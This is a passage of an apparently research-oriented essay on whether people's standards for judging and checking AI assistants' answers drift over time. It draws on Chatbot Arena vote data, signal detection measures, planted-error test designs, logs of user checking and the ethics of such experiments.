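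The flat ranking still does not prove that discrimination was unchanged, because a higher threshold also changes which votes are decisive. In an invented example, 100 votes are decisive. In 80 of them at least one answer is good, and the stronger model wins 56 (70%). In the other 20 both answers are mediocre, and the stronger model wins 10 (50%). Its overall share is 66%. If voters now reject both answers in those 20 cases, its share should rise to 70%. If it stayed at 66%, that would mean voters had become slightly worse at judging the other 80. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold need not leave the ranking unchanged.

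The ranking was also less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, but settled by December.

"Stronger" also means only that other visitors preferred the model. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but if most visitors overlooked the same invented source, the ratings would not reflect that error. Planting errors in a trial would let researchers check users' judgments against known mistakes instead of popular opinion.

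### A higher threshold or closer scrutiny

Voters may judge more harshly because they have a higher threshold or because they look more closely, and we cannot tell which from the votes. If the bookkeeper rejects a tax summary in June that she would have accepted in January, she may have become more demanding or learned to look for missing exceptions. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in both cases.

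The flat ranking slightly favors a higher threshold over closer scrutiny, because people who examine answers more closely might pick the stronger model more often. But if both models tend to make the same mistakes, closer scrutiny makes both answers look worse and may not change which one wins. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two explanations apart. If the bookkeeper now finds more of the flaws, she is scrutinizing answers more closely. If she finds the same flaws as before but accepts fewer answers, her threshold has risen.

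### Removing the drift with frozen references

Anyone who wants to compare absolute verdicts from different months needs to remove the drift. Chen and colleagues tested a method called re-anchoring, which uses other frozen models as a reference. For a model such as gpt-4-0613, it works as follows:

1. Set aside every pair that includes gpt-4-0613.
2. Use the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much the rejection rate differed in each month from a base month.
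3. Subtract each month's difference from the verdicts on gpt-4-0613's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend that remains.

If visitors rejected both answers in 12% of gpt-4-0613's comparisons in January and 20% in June, and rejections on the other pairs rose by 7 points over the same months, the adjusted figure for June is 13%. Only one point of the rise is then specific to gpt-4-0613, although the model might seem to have become worse if the figures were not adjusted.

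The researchers made this adjustment for eighteen models with many votes. Before it, rejections had risen significantly for seventeen of them, and the average trend was +1.40 points a month. Afterward, the average trend was +0.19 points a month, and rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. Because the researchers never used a model's own pairs to estimate its correction, the result shows that most of the drift was common to all the models.

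All the frozen models could do worse together because visitors started asking harder questions, not only because the judges' standards changed. Re-anchoring would remove both effects, so the method is better for checking whether a particular product has declined than for measuring standards. Chen and colleagues note that saved answers to saved prompts would be a stricter reference because they also keep the task the same.

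In a randomized trial, the comparison arm serves much the same purpose. If a company releases an impressive new model in week three and everyone in the trial hears about it, thresholds may rise in both arms, but the difference between the arms will still show the effect of the treatment as long as the news affects both equally.

### Did better models raise the standard?

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory. They argue that people judge each model against all the AI they have experienced, so their standards rise as AI improves. The timing fits this explanation, but because the average strength of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over the period, it would also fit anything else that grew steadily, such as press coverage of AI's mistakes.

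A more direct test is possible because Arena, not the visitor, chooses which models appear, so whether a visitor has just seen a strong model is largely a matter of chance. Visitors were no harsher after seeing a strong model. For every 100 rating points of extra strength in the previous comparison, rejections in the next one changed by −0.11 points (standard error 0.09).

This result rules out a strong immediate contrast but not slow adaptation. Across months, the rejection rate rose by 7.32 percentage points for every 100-point rise in the models' average rating. If adaptation caused all of that rise, and each comparison made up 1% of a visitor's reference point, seeing a model 100 points stronger would raise the next rejection rate by about 0.07 percentage points. That is roughly the largest effect consistent with the data, so each comparison would have to make up about 1% or less of the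 reference point. Such a small share is plausible for someone who also uses AI elsewhere, since an Arena comparison may take only a minute.

Research on synthetic speech provides some independent evidence. Listeners usually rate recordings from 1 to 5, and researchers report the average, called the mean opinion score. *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022) retested systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, and the old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2021) had 304 listeners rate samples from 187 systems, most of them entries in competitions since 2008. Within each competition, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 or higher, although the overall level of the scores had shifted. As on Arena, the ranking of systems was more stable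 than absolute judgments of their quality.

But the old systems may have scored lower because listeners heard them next to better ones, not because listeners' standards had risen over the years. Later experiments by Le Maguer and colleagues found that a system's score depends on the quality of the other systems in the test, according to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*. *MOS vs. AB* (Camp, Kenter and colleagues, 2023) repeated tests in which listeners heard only one system, all within about a year. The average difference in scores was 0.015 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had chosen a period too short for them to expect a decline, so this does not show that standards would stay the same for longer.

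### Data since August 2024

Chen and colleagues published their study in November 2026, and other researchers do not yet appear to have replied to or repeated it. LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, released newer votes with about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The release includes "both are bad" votes and the full text of prompts and answers, so researchers could check directly whether prompts had become harder. They could not simply compare verdicts on identical prompts, because visitors' prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes.

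Comparing the 2025 rejection rate with the earlier one would also be misleading. LMArena reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding. In May 2025 it introduced a new version of the site, where visitors can continue a conversation after voting, with two newly chosen models that receive earlier answers as context. A fair comparison would use only the first vote in each conversation, and only pairs of frozen models that appear in both datasets.

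The site's published scores also cannot show whether visitors' standards have changed. To compare scores over time, LMArena fixed one model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1114 and scored all the others relative to it. If visitors became equally strict about every model, these relative scores would not change. Data are still accumulating, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists models added as recently as October 2026.

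### Someone who uses one assistant

The Arena results are strong evidence that people's judgments of unchanged models can shift considerably within months. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that using an assistant lowers standards, because Arena's visitors differ from ordinary users in ways that probably raise their standards. These visitors chose to use a site for comparing AI models, where they saw two at a time from a selection that kept improving. The bookkeeper sees only her own assistant, so adaptation-level theory predicts that her threshold will drift toward the quality of its answers, while an Arena visitor's will rise as the models improve.

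An Arena visitor can also reject an answer without having to do any more work. When the bookkeeper rejects a letter, she has to fix it or write it herself, so she has a reason to accept drafts that she would vote against on Arena.

People chose whether to use Arena, and the comparisons within voters include only those who came back. People who now accept almost any answer may have little interest in comparing models. If they stop visiting, the remaining voters will disproportionately be people whose standards have risen.

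Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid these problems. Researchers would randomly give people stronger or weaker AI for similar tasks, then have everyone judge the same saved pairs of answers. Participants would choose the better answer in each pair and say separately whether each one was acceptable, then repeat both judgments later. To learn about people like the bookkeeper, the researchers could have one group use a single frozen assistant for several weeks and another use the same assistant while regularly seeing answers from better ones. If the threshold for an acceptable answer fell in the first group and rose in the second, the Arena results and the worry about lowered standards could both be right.

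## Testing whether users can tell good answers from bad ones

Chen and colleagues want to collect judgments of which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each judgment. Researchers have long used the theory to study how people detect faint sounds or find tumors on mammograms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

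### Discrimination and the criterion

Suppose the bookkeeper judges 200 saved tax summaries. Half are sound, and researchers have planted an error in each of the others. Her hit rate, H, is the share of good summaries she accepts. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad ones she accepts. Discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

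The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.80 becomes 0.842 and 0.30 becomes −0.524. If d′ is 0, she accepts bad summaries as often as good ones. She leans toward accepting summaries if c is negative and toward rejecting them if it is positive.

In the first week she accepts 80 of the 100 good summaries and 30 of the 100 bad ones, so d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, and c is about −0.16. The table compares these results with two possible sets of verdicts after two months.

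| Situation | H | F | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Week 8, lower threshold | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1.38 | −0.49 | 73% |
| Week 8, lost discrimination | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.97 | −0.36 | 67.5% |

If her threshold drops, she accepts more summaries, both good and bad, but can still tell them apart as well as before. Given one of each, she would still prefer the good one about 83% of the time, but 12 more of the 100 bad summaries would go out to clients. If she instead gets worse at telling them apart, she accepts as many good summaries as before and 15 more bad ones, and she would prefer the good one only about 75% of the time.

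Her c also changes in the last row, which is easy to misread as a lower standard. The theory assumes that her impressions of good and bad answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and c measures where her threshold sits relative to their midpoint. If she overlooks flaws, bad answers look better to her, so their curve moves up and the midpoint moves with it, which changes c even if her threshold hasn't moved. A change in c is therefore much easier to interpret when d′ has stayed the same.

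Average ratings can hide whether discrimination or the criterion has changed. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes an example from Bad News, an online game that teaches people to recognize misinformation techniques. Players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as evidence that it worked. A later reanalysis separated the two measures. In all but two cases, players had become more skeptical of headlines in general, including true ones, and no better at telling true from fake.

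Even a clean shift in c has more than one explanation. If the bookkeeper has come to like the assistant's style, every summary may look a little better to her. Both curves then move up together, and H and F rise exactly as they would if she had lowered her threshold. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* raises a similar doubt about whether the game's players found the headlines less believable or used the rating scale differently. Asking the bookkeeper whether she would send the summary to a client, instead of asking her to rate it, addresses only the problem of how she uses the scale.

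### When it makes sense to accept more

A lower criterion can be a sensible response to a better assistant. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, calculate the expected value of a criterion by adding up the payoffs of the four possible outcomes (accepting or rejecting a good or a bad item), each weighted by its probability. For two bell curves of equal width, it follows that the best criterion is

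best c = ln[(p / (1 − p)) × (A / R)] / d′

where p is the share of answers that are bad, A is the cost of accepting a bad answer, and R is the cost of rejecting a good one.

If the two mistakes are equally serious, the bookkeeper's first criterion of −0.16 is best when about 45% of the summaries are bad, and her later criterion of −0.49 is best when about 34% are bad. So if the share of bad summaries in her daily work had fallen from about 45% to about 34%, a rational bookkeeper would have made the same change. Better answers would explain the change, so it would not count as a lowered standard.

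The harm from each kind of error matters just as much. Suppose a third of the summaries are bad and sending a bad one does ten times as much harm as needlessly rewriting a good one. The best criterion is then about 1.17. She would let through only 3% of the bad summaries, but she would also reject about two-thirds of the good ones. If appointment reminders have the same share of bad drafts but both errors are equally harmful, the best criterion is about −0.50, so she could reasonably be strict with summaries and lenient with reminders.

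A test of changing standards therefore has to use the same mix of good and bad answers in every wave and tell participants the same stakes. Research on visual search suggests that the mix can have a strong effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease in medical images. When targets were rare, people were much more likely to answer that there was none. Their criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations, although smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Discrimination changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

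The shift was larger when researchers told people after each trial whether they were right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had novices sort images of blood cells as normal or abnormal, and cut the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback, people became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Those who then moved to a block without feedback stayed reluctant, even though half the cells were abnormal again.

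Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. Similarly, as an assistant gives fewer bad answers, its users might start to count mediocre ones as bad, which could have contributed to the harsher verdicts on Chatbot Arena.

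Participants will arrive at each test with expectations from weeks of daily use. A heavy user of a good assistant, for example, may expect one bad answer in twenty. Those expectations should matter less if researchers tell everyone that half the answers are bad and pay everyone by the same rule. If heavy users still accept more answers than light users do, a lowered standard becomes a more likely explanation. Lynn and colleagues note that people in experiments do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs, so researchers should compare the trial arms with each other rather than with the calculated optimum.

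### A month of judging news with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, measured people's judgment with and without AI over four weeks. They recruited 105 people online and analyzed the 67 who finished and passed the attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each participant went through three steps:

1. They judged four news items alone. Each item was a headline with an image, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes.
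2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds per item, and judged them again. The chatbot looked up the headline and tried to persuade them of the right answer.
3. They judged four new items alone.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before | +21.3 |
| Alone, before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 (not significant) |
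| Alone, after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The chatbot clearly helped people while they were using it, but nothing suggests that they learned to detect misinformation without it. Rani and colleagues go further, concluding from the 15.3-point fall that AI may ultimately degrade people's ability to detect misinformation.

Nearly all of that fall came from the fakes, where accuracy in the last step dropped by 12.9 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real news was stable. If accepting an item means judging it real, H stayed about the same and F rose, as in the example of the bookkeeper losing discrimination. If people had become more willing to believe everything, H would have risen too, unless they were already accepting almost all the real news.

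The study had no group that did the same task without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so accuracy might have fallen over the three sessions even without it. Fatigue is a plausible cause, because the last four items came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes. But tiredness within a session would have lowered accuracy in week 0 too, so it explains the fall only if people tired sooner or cared less by the third session. That seems quite possible for a repetitive online task paying $8 a session.

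Rani and colleagues suggest dependence or fatigue within a session as a partial cause, since accuracy before using the chatbot did not fall as much. But the 8.5-point difference between the two declines could easily be chance, because its standard error is roughly 6 points if the two estimates are independent. The data are compatible with a similar decline in both steps, and also with no decline before using the chatbot.

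The news items may also have differed in difficulty from week to week. The study used 49 items, and each person judged only two new fakes in the last step of each session. Rani and colleagues say they drew items at random but don't mention matching the weeks for difficulty. Their regression accounts for differences between people but not between items, so a few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 could have lowered the scores and made the result look more certain than it was.

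Another study of the game Bad News tested 1,002 people in India before and after they played, using different headlines each time. Their ability to tell true headlines from fake ones appeared to improve by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone had received the same set first, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them. The average chance that a participant would rate a true headline above a fake one was 73% before the game and 72% after. The 74 people who received the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so easier headlines may not fully explain the earlier result. Each test had only two true and six fake headlines, so results could vary a lot from study to study.

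The decline that Rani and colleagues found is a good reason to run a larger trial with a comparison group, but their study is weak evidence that AI use caused it. The study also provides little evidence about standards for AI answers, because participants judged news, and the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misclassified. People who rarely or never saw the chatbot make a mistake had little reason to question it. Participants also seem to have judged their own progress poorly. In their written comments, 18 of the 67 went from skepticism to confidence in the AI, and some of them credited it with teaching them to spot fakes, although the group as a whole had not improved.

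### Scoring good and bad advice separately

To estimate discrimination, researchers need to know what people do with correct output as well as with mistakes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses and measured how much of it reached people's finished work, a score similar to F. Someone who ignored everything the chatbot wrote would do very well on this score, and researchers would need a matching score for correct information to see that this person had ignored good answers too.

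*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes overreliance, which is relying on bad output, from underreliance, which is failing to rely on good output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scored both in an experiment on AI-assisted writing. It counted undetected errors as overreliance, and unnecessary corrections or doubts about error-free outputs as underreliance. If each score is a simple share of outputs, F is the overreliance rate and H is 1 minus the underreliance rate, so researchers could calculate d′ and c from results that many studies of this kind already collect.

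*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

With H at 0.34 and F at 0.20, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad and very reluctant to take either. The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements, while people's final decisions were right in about 52%. They would have made fewer mistakes by always accepting the AI's answer, without getting any better at judging it. If their acceptance had risen over several weeks, a researcher might have reported falling standards even though people were making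 better decisions. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, though, and a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

The bookkeeper, by contrast, usually reads the assistant's summary before forming her own view, and people can be much less skeptical in that situation. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions with help from an assistant called Theta. When Theta was right, they were right 67% of the time. When it was wrong, they gave wrong answers 75% of the time and were slightly more confident. If about nine in ten of those wrong answers repeated Theta's mistake, participants accepted its mistakes as often as its correct answers.

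The score may have been low when Theta was wrong because its wrong answers seemed intuitively right and the correct answers did not. The measured d′ can therefore depend largely on which errors are planted. The bookkeeper might catch every wrong date but miss every misapplied tax rule that sounds like common sense. A change in d′ between two waves is meaningful only if both waves contain the same kinds of errors.

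### Building a bank of saved answers

A usable test needs a large bank of answers to the kind of task participants do at work. For three waves of 40 answers each, researchers could choose 120 tasks and prepare two answers to each, one sound and one with a single planted error. Each participant would see only one of the two answers to a task, since anyone who saw both could find the error by comparing them. The errors should resemble mistakes that current assistants make.

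The good and bad versions of each answer should match in style and length. A summary that omits an exception will be shorter than the good one unless the researchers add some harmless detail, and participants could learn to reject short answers without reading them closely. In a study by Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 participants worked in online groups and then tried to tell which teammates were AI. Their d′ was only 0.12, although software could classify the teammates very accurately from the same conversations. Participants relied on surface cues such as speed and fluency, which were only weakly related to whether a teammate was AI. If the bad answers in a bank were also clumsily written, people who judge by fluency would get a high d′ but miss errors in fluent answers.

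Independent specialists should then score every answer without knowing which ones contain planted errors. They might disagree roughly as often as the three experts in the blood cell study, who all agreed on 547 of 748 images (73%). Those experts also rated each image's difficulty, which let Lyu and colleagues sort the images from clearly normal to clearly abnormal. A bank of answers needs clear cases for measuring d′. It should also include some borderline cases, scored separately, because a small change in a user's threshold will affect verdicts on those most.

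Researchers would divide the tasks into three sets of similar difficulty and rotate them, so that a third of the participants in each arm start with each set. Everyone then sees new answers at every wave. Because each set appears equally often at each wave, a set that turns out to be harder than expected lowers the scores at all three waves equally.

Participants should judge the answers without an assistant, because otherwise the test would partly measure the assistant. They also need a fair chance of finding each error, so a tax summary, for example, should appear on the screen next to the relevant rule. The answers should carry no product name, and some should come from other models, in case heavy users are lenient toward a style they recognize. Participants should not learn whether their verdicts were right until the trial is over, because feedback can change how readily they call an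 answer bad.

Participants would decide whether to send each answer as it stands, then rate their confidence. The ratings are useful because the formula for d′ assumes that impressions of good and bad answers vary equally. Impressions of bad answers probably vary more, because some are slightly flawed and others absurd. Suppose their distribution is one and a half times as wide as that for good answers, and the bookkeeper starts with the same rates as before. If she lowers her threshold until H reaches 0.88, F rises only to 0.38, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.48. Her discrimination would seem to have improved, although only her threshold had changed. With confidence ratings, researchers can estimate H and F at several thresholds and compare whole curves of H against F, as Seabrooke and colleagues did.

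The test also needs enough answers per person. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), each participant received one response that followed the instructions and two that each broke one of them. This can work for comparing groups, but not for estimating an individual's d′, because a person with one good answer can only have an H of 0 or 1, and z is infinite for both. A common correction, which Caruso and colleagues used, replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. With one item, both become 0.5, which erases the difference between them. With 20 good answers, an H of 1 becomes 0.975. Even then, one person's d′ is only a rough estimate, so the useful comparison is between the arms' averages.

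### Practice, subject matter and daily use

People may get better at the test by taking it. After 40 answers, the bookkeeper may notice that the errors tend to be missing exceptions or wrong thresholds, and look for those next time. The comparison arm gets the same practice, so most of this effect cancels out unless practice helps one arm more, for example because heavy users were already near their best. The first test could also make people more careful with their own assistant for weeks, which would hide the change the trial is meant to detect. To check for both problems, researchers could randomly assign some participants in each arm to take only the final test.

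How well users tell good answers from bad ones also depends on the subject. After two months of reading the assistant's tax summaries, the bookkeeper might know more about tax but be worse at spotting a badly phrased letter, because she no longer writes letters herself. An average across subjects could show no change. The test should cover tasks that participants do with the assistant, tasks they still do themselves, and a subject they rarely deal with, and researchers should report a separate d′ for each. A decline only in the work participants have handed over would suggest that they are out of practice, while a decline in everything would suggest a more general cause, such as boredom with the test.

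The hardest problem is that people may be able to spot bad answers but not bother to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news when researchers asked them to judge it, with an effect size of 1.12. This suggests that when people fall for false news elsewhere, they may lack motivation more than skill. The bookkeeper's test also can't show whether she would bother to look for bad summaries at work, because during the test she knows that half are bad and is paid to find them. On a busy afternoon, she sees mostly good summaries and nobody asks her to judge them.

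A fall in d′ would therefore be more informative than a stable d′. Heavy users who can no longer find errors even when looking for them are unlikely to find them at work, but those who still can may be letting errors through every day. If participants consented to occasional planted errors, researchers could check this by slipping a few answers from the bank into their ordinary work and correcting each one before it reached a client. The bookkeeper might reject 70% of the bad summaries in the test but only 30% of similar ones at work. Part of that gap could arise because she expects fewer errors at work, so the researchers would also need to know how much she checked.

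## Measuring how much users check

Surveys that ask people how often they check AI answers have produced very different results. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an assistant tells them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked Americans an open-ended question in May 2025, and 13% of those who gave a usable answer said they always check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 14 people, about 1%, said they always check. Differences in question wording and in who took part probably explain much of the variation.

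People may also check less than they say, so a trial needs to record what they do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often people hovered over or clicked on an assistant's references. Hover and click rates both stayed below 25% on every platform, although satisfaction was high. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with 303 people in which about three-quarters felt confident of noticing AI risks, but few noticed the ones they encountered.

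### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|
| Time before accepting an answer | A distracted user looks careful, and a practiced one looks careless |
| Sources opened | Whether the user read them, and any search on another device |
| Tests run, such as repeating a calculation | Whether the test could have found the error |
| Edits made | Checks that found nothing wrong; changes of wording look like checks |
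| Follow-up challenges in the chat | Any checking outside the chat |
| Bids for an answer, or for a check on it | What people do when they are busy and nobody asks for a price |

The most common check may be reasoning through the output, which leaves no trace in a log except the time it takes. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 70.7% and 82.4% of the students who used a language model for an assignment said they had reasoned through its output. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study of 21 programmers who spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying suggestions from Copilot, a coding assistant. The programmers labeled their own sessions afterward, which helps separate checking from distraction but relies on their memory.

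Chat logs cover far more people. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify how users replied to assistants in two large collections of conversations. Of 368,644 replies to an answer that users could have checked, 28.7% challenged the answer by asking for support or disputing it. The paper counted the rest as accepting, but some of those users may have opened a source or searched elsewhere first. Challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users challenged the assistant in more than 70% of their replies. A small change in who uses an assistant could therefore shift the average a lot, so researchers should follow the same people over time.

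How much checking a log misses also depends on the task. In Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, users checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points, in conversations where the company's assistant, Claude, produced something like code or a document. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* reports a sample of nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026. The users who checked less may have been less careful, or they may have run the code or read the document somewhere Anthropic could not see.

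Researchers can avoid some of these gaps by putting everything a participant needs in one window. If the bookkeeper has the tax rules, a calculator and a search box next to each summary, the log will record most of what she does.

### What people will pay

Researchers can measure reliance in money by having people bid to use an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures assigned at random. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, because the bid affects whether they buy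 but not how much they pay.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents while this value fell by 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have expected a different success rate from the demonstration's. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the failures came on simple or complex diagrams.

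These bids measure demand for the assistant, but someone can bid a lot for it and still check everything it writes. Researchers could measure demand for checking by showing people an answer and letting them bid for an expert's review of it.

### When checking less makes sense

A check is worth its cost when

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

Suppose one in five of the bookkeeper's tax summaries contains an error. A check catches an error 70% of the time, an error that gets through costs $10, and each check takes $1 worth of her time. The average check prevents 0.20 × 0.7 × $10 = $1.40 in losses, so she gains 40 cents. If the assistant improves and only one summary in ten contains an error, the average check prevents $0.70 in losses, so she loses 30 cents. She should then stop checking, even if she cares about errors as much as before.

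At these costs, checking pays only if the error rate is above one in seven (about 14%). The cost of an error matters just as much as the error rate. If an error costs $50, a check returns $3.50 even at the lower error rate. Checking is somewhat less worthwhile than the rule indicates, because the rule leaves out the harm she does when she "corrects" a summary that was right.

Whether users check also depends on who bears the loss. If the client bears $8 of the $10 and the bookkeeper considers only her own $2, a check saves her an average of 28 cents at the original error rate. She would stop checking, even though the checks save her and the client together more than they cost. A trial should therefore tell participants what each error costs and deduct that amount from their pay.

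Users may also check less because they have stopped giving the assistant risky work, and their remaining tasks need less checking. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes 22 people who had given up using language models for some tasks but still used them for others. One of them no longer asked for research papers, because sorting through invented ones would take as long as finding real ones.

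A fall in checking suggests a lowered standard only if the tasks, the error rate, the stakes, and the time and effort a check takes have stayed the same. These change in ordinary work, so it is more informative to measure whether people still check most where the risk is greatest.

### Checking that follows risk

Researchers can measure this by taking the share of risky answers a person checks and subtracting the share of safe answers they check. In the invented example below, the bookkeeper receives equal numbers of risky and safe answers. In all three versions of week 8, she checks 45% of all answers, down from 70%.

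| Situation | Risky answers checked | Safe answers checked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Week 8, fewer needless checks | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Week 8, less attention to risk | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Week 8, equal decline | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

When a user drops only needless checks, she is as careful as before with risky answers. When she pays less attention to risk, she leaves half of the risky answers unchecked while still checking many safe ones. When her checking declines equally for risky and safe answers, the difference between the two rates is unchanged, but the share of risky answers she leaves unchecked rises from 20% to 45%. Researchers should therefore report the checking rate for risky answers as well as the difference.

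An answer can be risky because an error would do serious harm or because an error is likely. Researchers can separate the two by planting errors in half of the high-stakes answers and half of the low-stakes ones. They can then compare how much people check high-stakes and low-stakes answers, to see whether effort goes where a mistake would do the most harm. Comparing flawed answers with sound ones shows whether people check when something is wrong, which depends partly on how well they can tell the two apart. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This habit fails when an error looks plausible, so the planted errors should include some that are easy to suspect and some that are not.

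*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) comes close to this design. The researchers gave 192 people eight medical questions with prepared AI answers, four of them wrong, and logged whether participants opened links or searched the web. They knew which answers were wrong and did not have to plant errors, because the model had made them itself.

Participants who saw ordinary answers said they had used a web search to check 57.0% of the wrong answers and 48.3% of the right ones, but the difference was not significant. Another group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. Logs recorded that this group used searches to check 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones.

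The group with the scores searched for 24.7% of answers, compared with 34.2% in the ordinary group. Their searches were better aimed, so counting searches alone would have given the misleading impression that the scores made people less vigilant. The better aim did not produce more correct answers, as accuracy was about 65% in both groups. Also, a significant difference in one group but not in the other doesn't prove that the two groups differ from each other.

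### The ethics of planting errors

Planting errors means deceiving participants. Anthis and colleagues had approval from an ethics board to arrange the failures in their demonstration, and they obtained participants' consent and debriefed them afterward. The worst outcome for their participants was losing a few cents on a diagram, but a planted error in a tax summary could harm a client who never agreed to take part.

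Planting errors is safest in realistic but invented cases, because the errors never leave the study. If researchers use real work instead and correct the errors before a client sees them, they should still exclude subjects such as medication, where a participant might act on a false statement before anyone can intervene.

Researchers can disclose in the consent form that some answers will contain deliberate mistakes, without identifying them. This warning will probably make people in both arms more careful, and if nearly everyone checks everything, the trial will have little chance of finding a difference. To limit this effect, researchers could give the warning only once, at enrollment, weeks before the first planted error.

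Telling participants about a planted error right away protects them from learning something false, but it also reveals that the assistant made a mistake, which can change how much they check afterward. For most errors, researchers can correct the document at once and tell the participant at the end of the trial. If the participant might use the false information elsewhere, researchers should tell them immediately and either exclude their later checks from the main analysis or analyze them separately. Planted errors should also be equally frequent in both arms, and rare, because too many would make a reliable assistant unreliable.

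A debriefing should list every planted error a participant saw, with the correct answer, since people may remember a false tax rule long after forgetting where they read it. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data. Employers should never see individual results, because someone could lose their job over a record of missed errors.

### Verification Learning Theory

The cost rule assumes that people know the error rate, but they have to learn it from experience. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models this learning and what people lose when they stop checking. In the modeled training exercise, an assistant judges whether some evidence supports a claim. The learner decides whether to examine the evidence, gives an answer, and then reads a correct explanation from another source.

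Learners begin with what they have been told about the assistant and adjust it with each verdict:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the stated reliability, n is the number of verdicts so far, and m is how many of them were right. The original statement counts as much as κ verdicts. People are less likely to check when perceived reliability is higher or checking takes more effort, and more likely to check when they trust their own judgment.

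Each check strengthens the learner's memory of the rule for judging that kind of evidence, and the memory fades between uses. Reading the explanation without checking first teaches much less. From these assumptions, Trattner derives several predictions:

- If people hear that an assistant errs but never see it happen, they check more at first and then gradually less.
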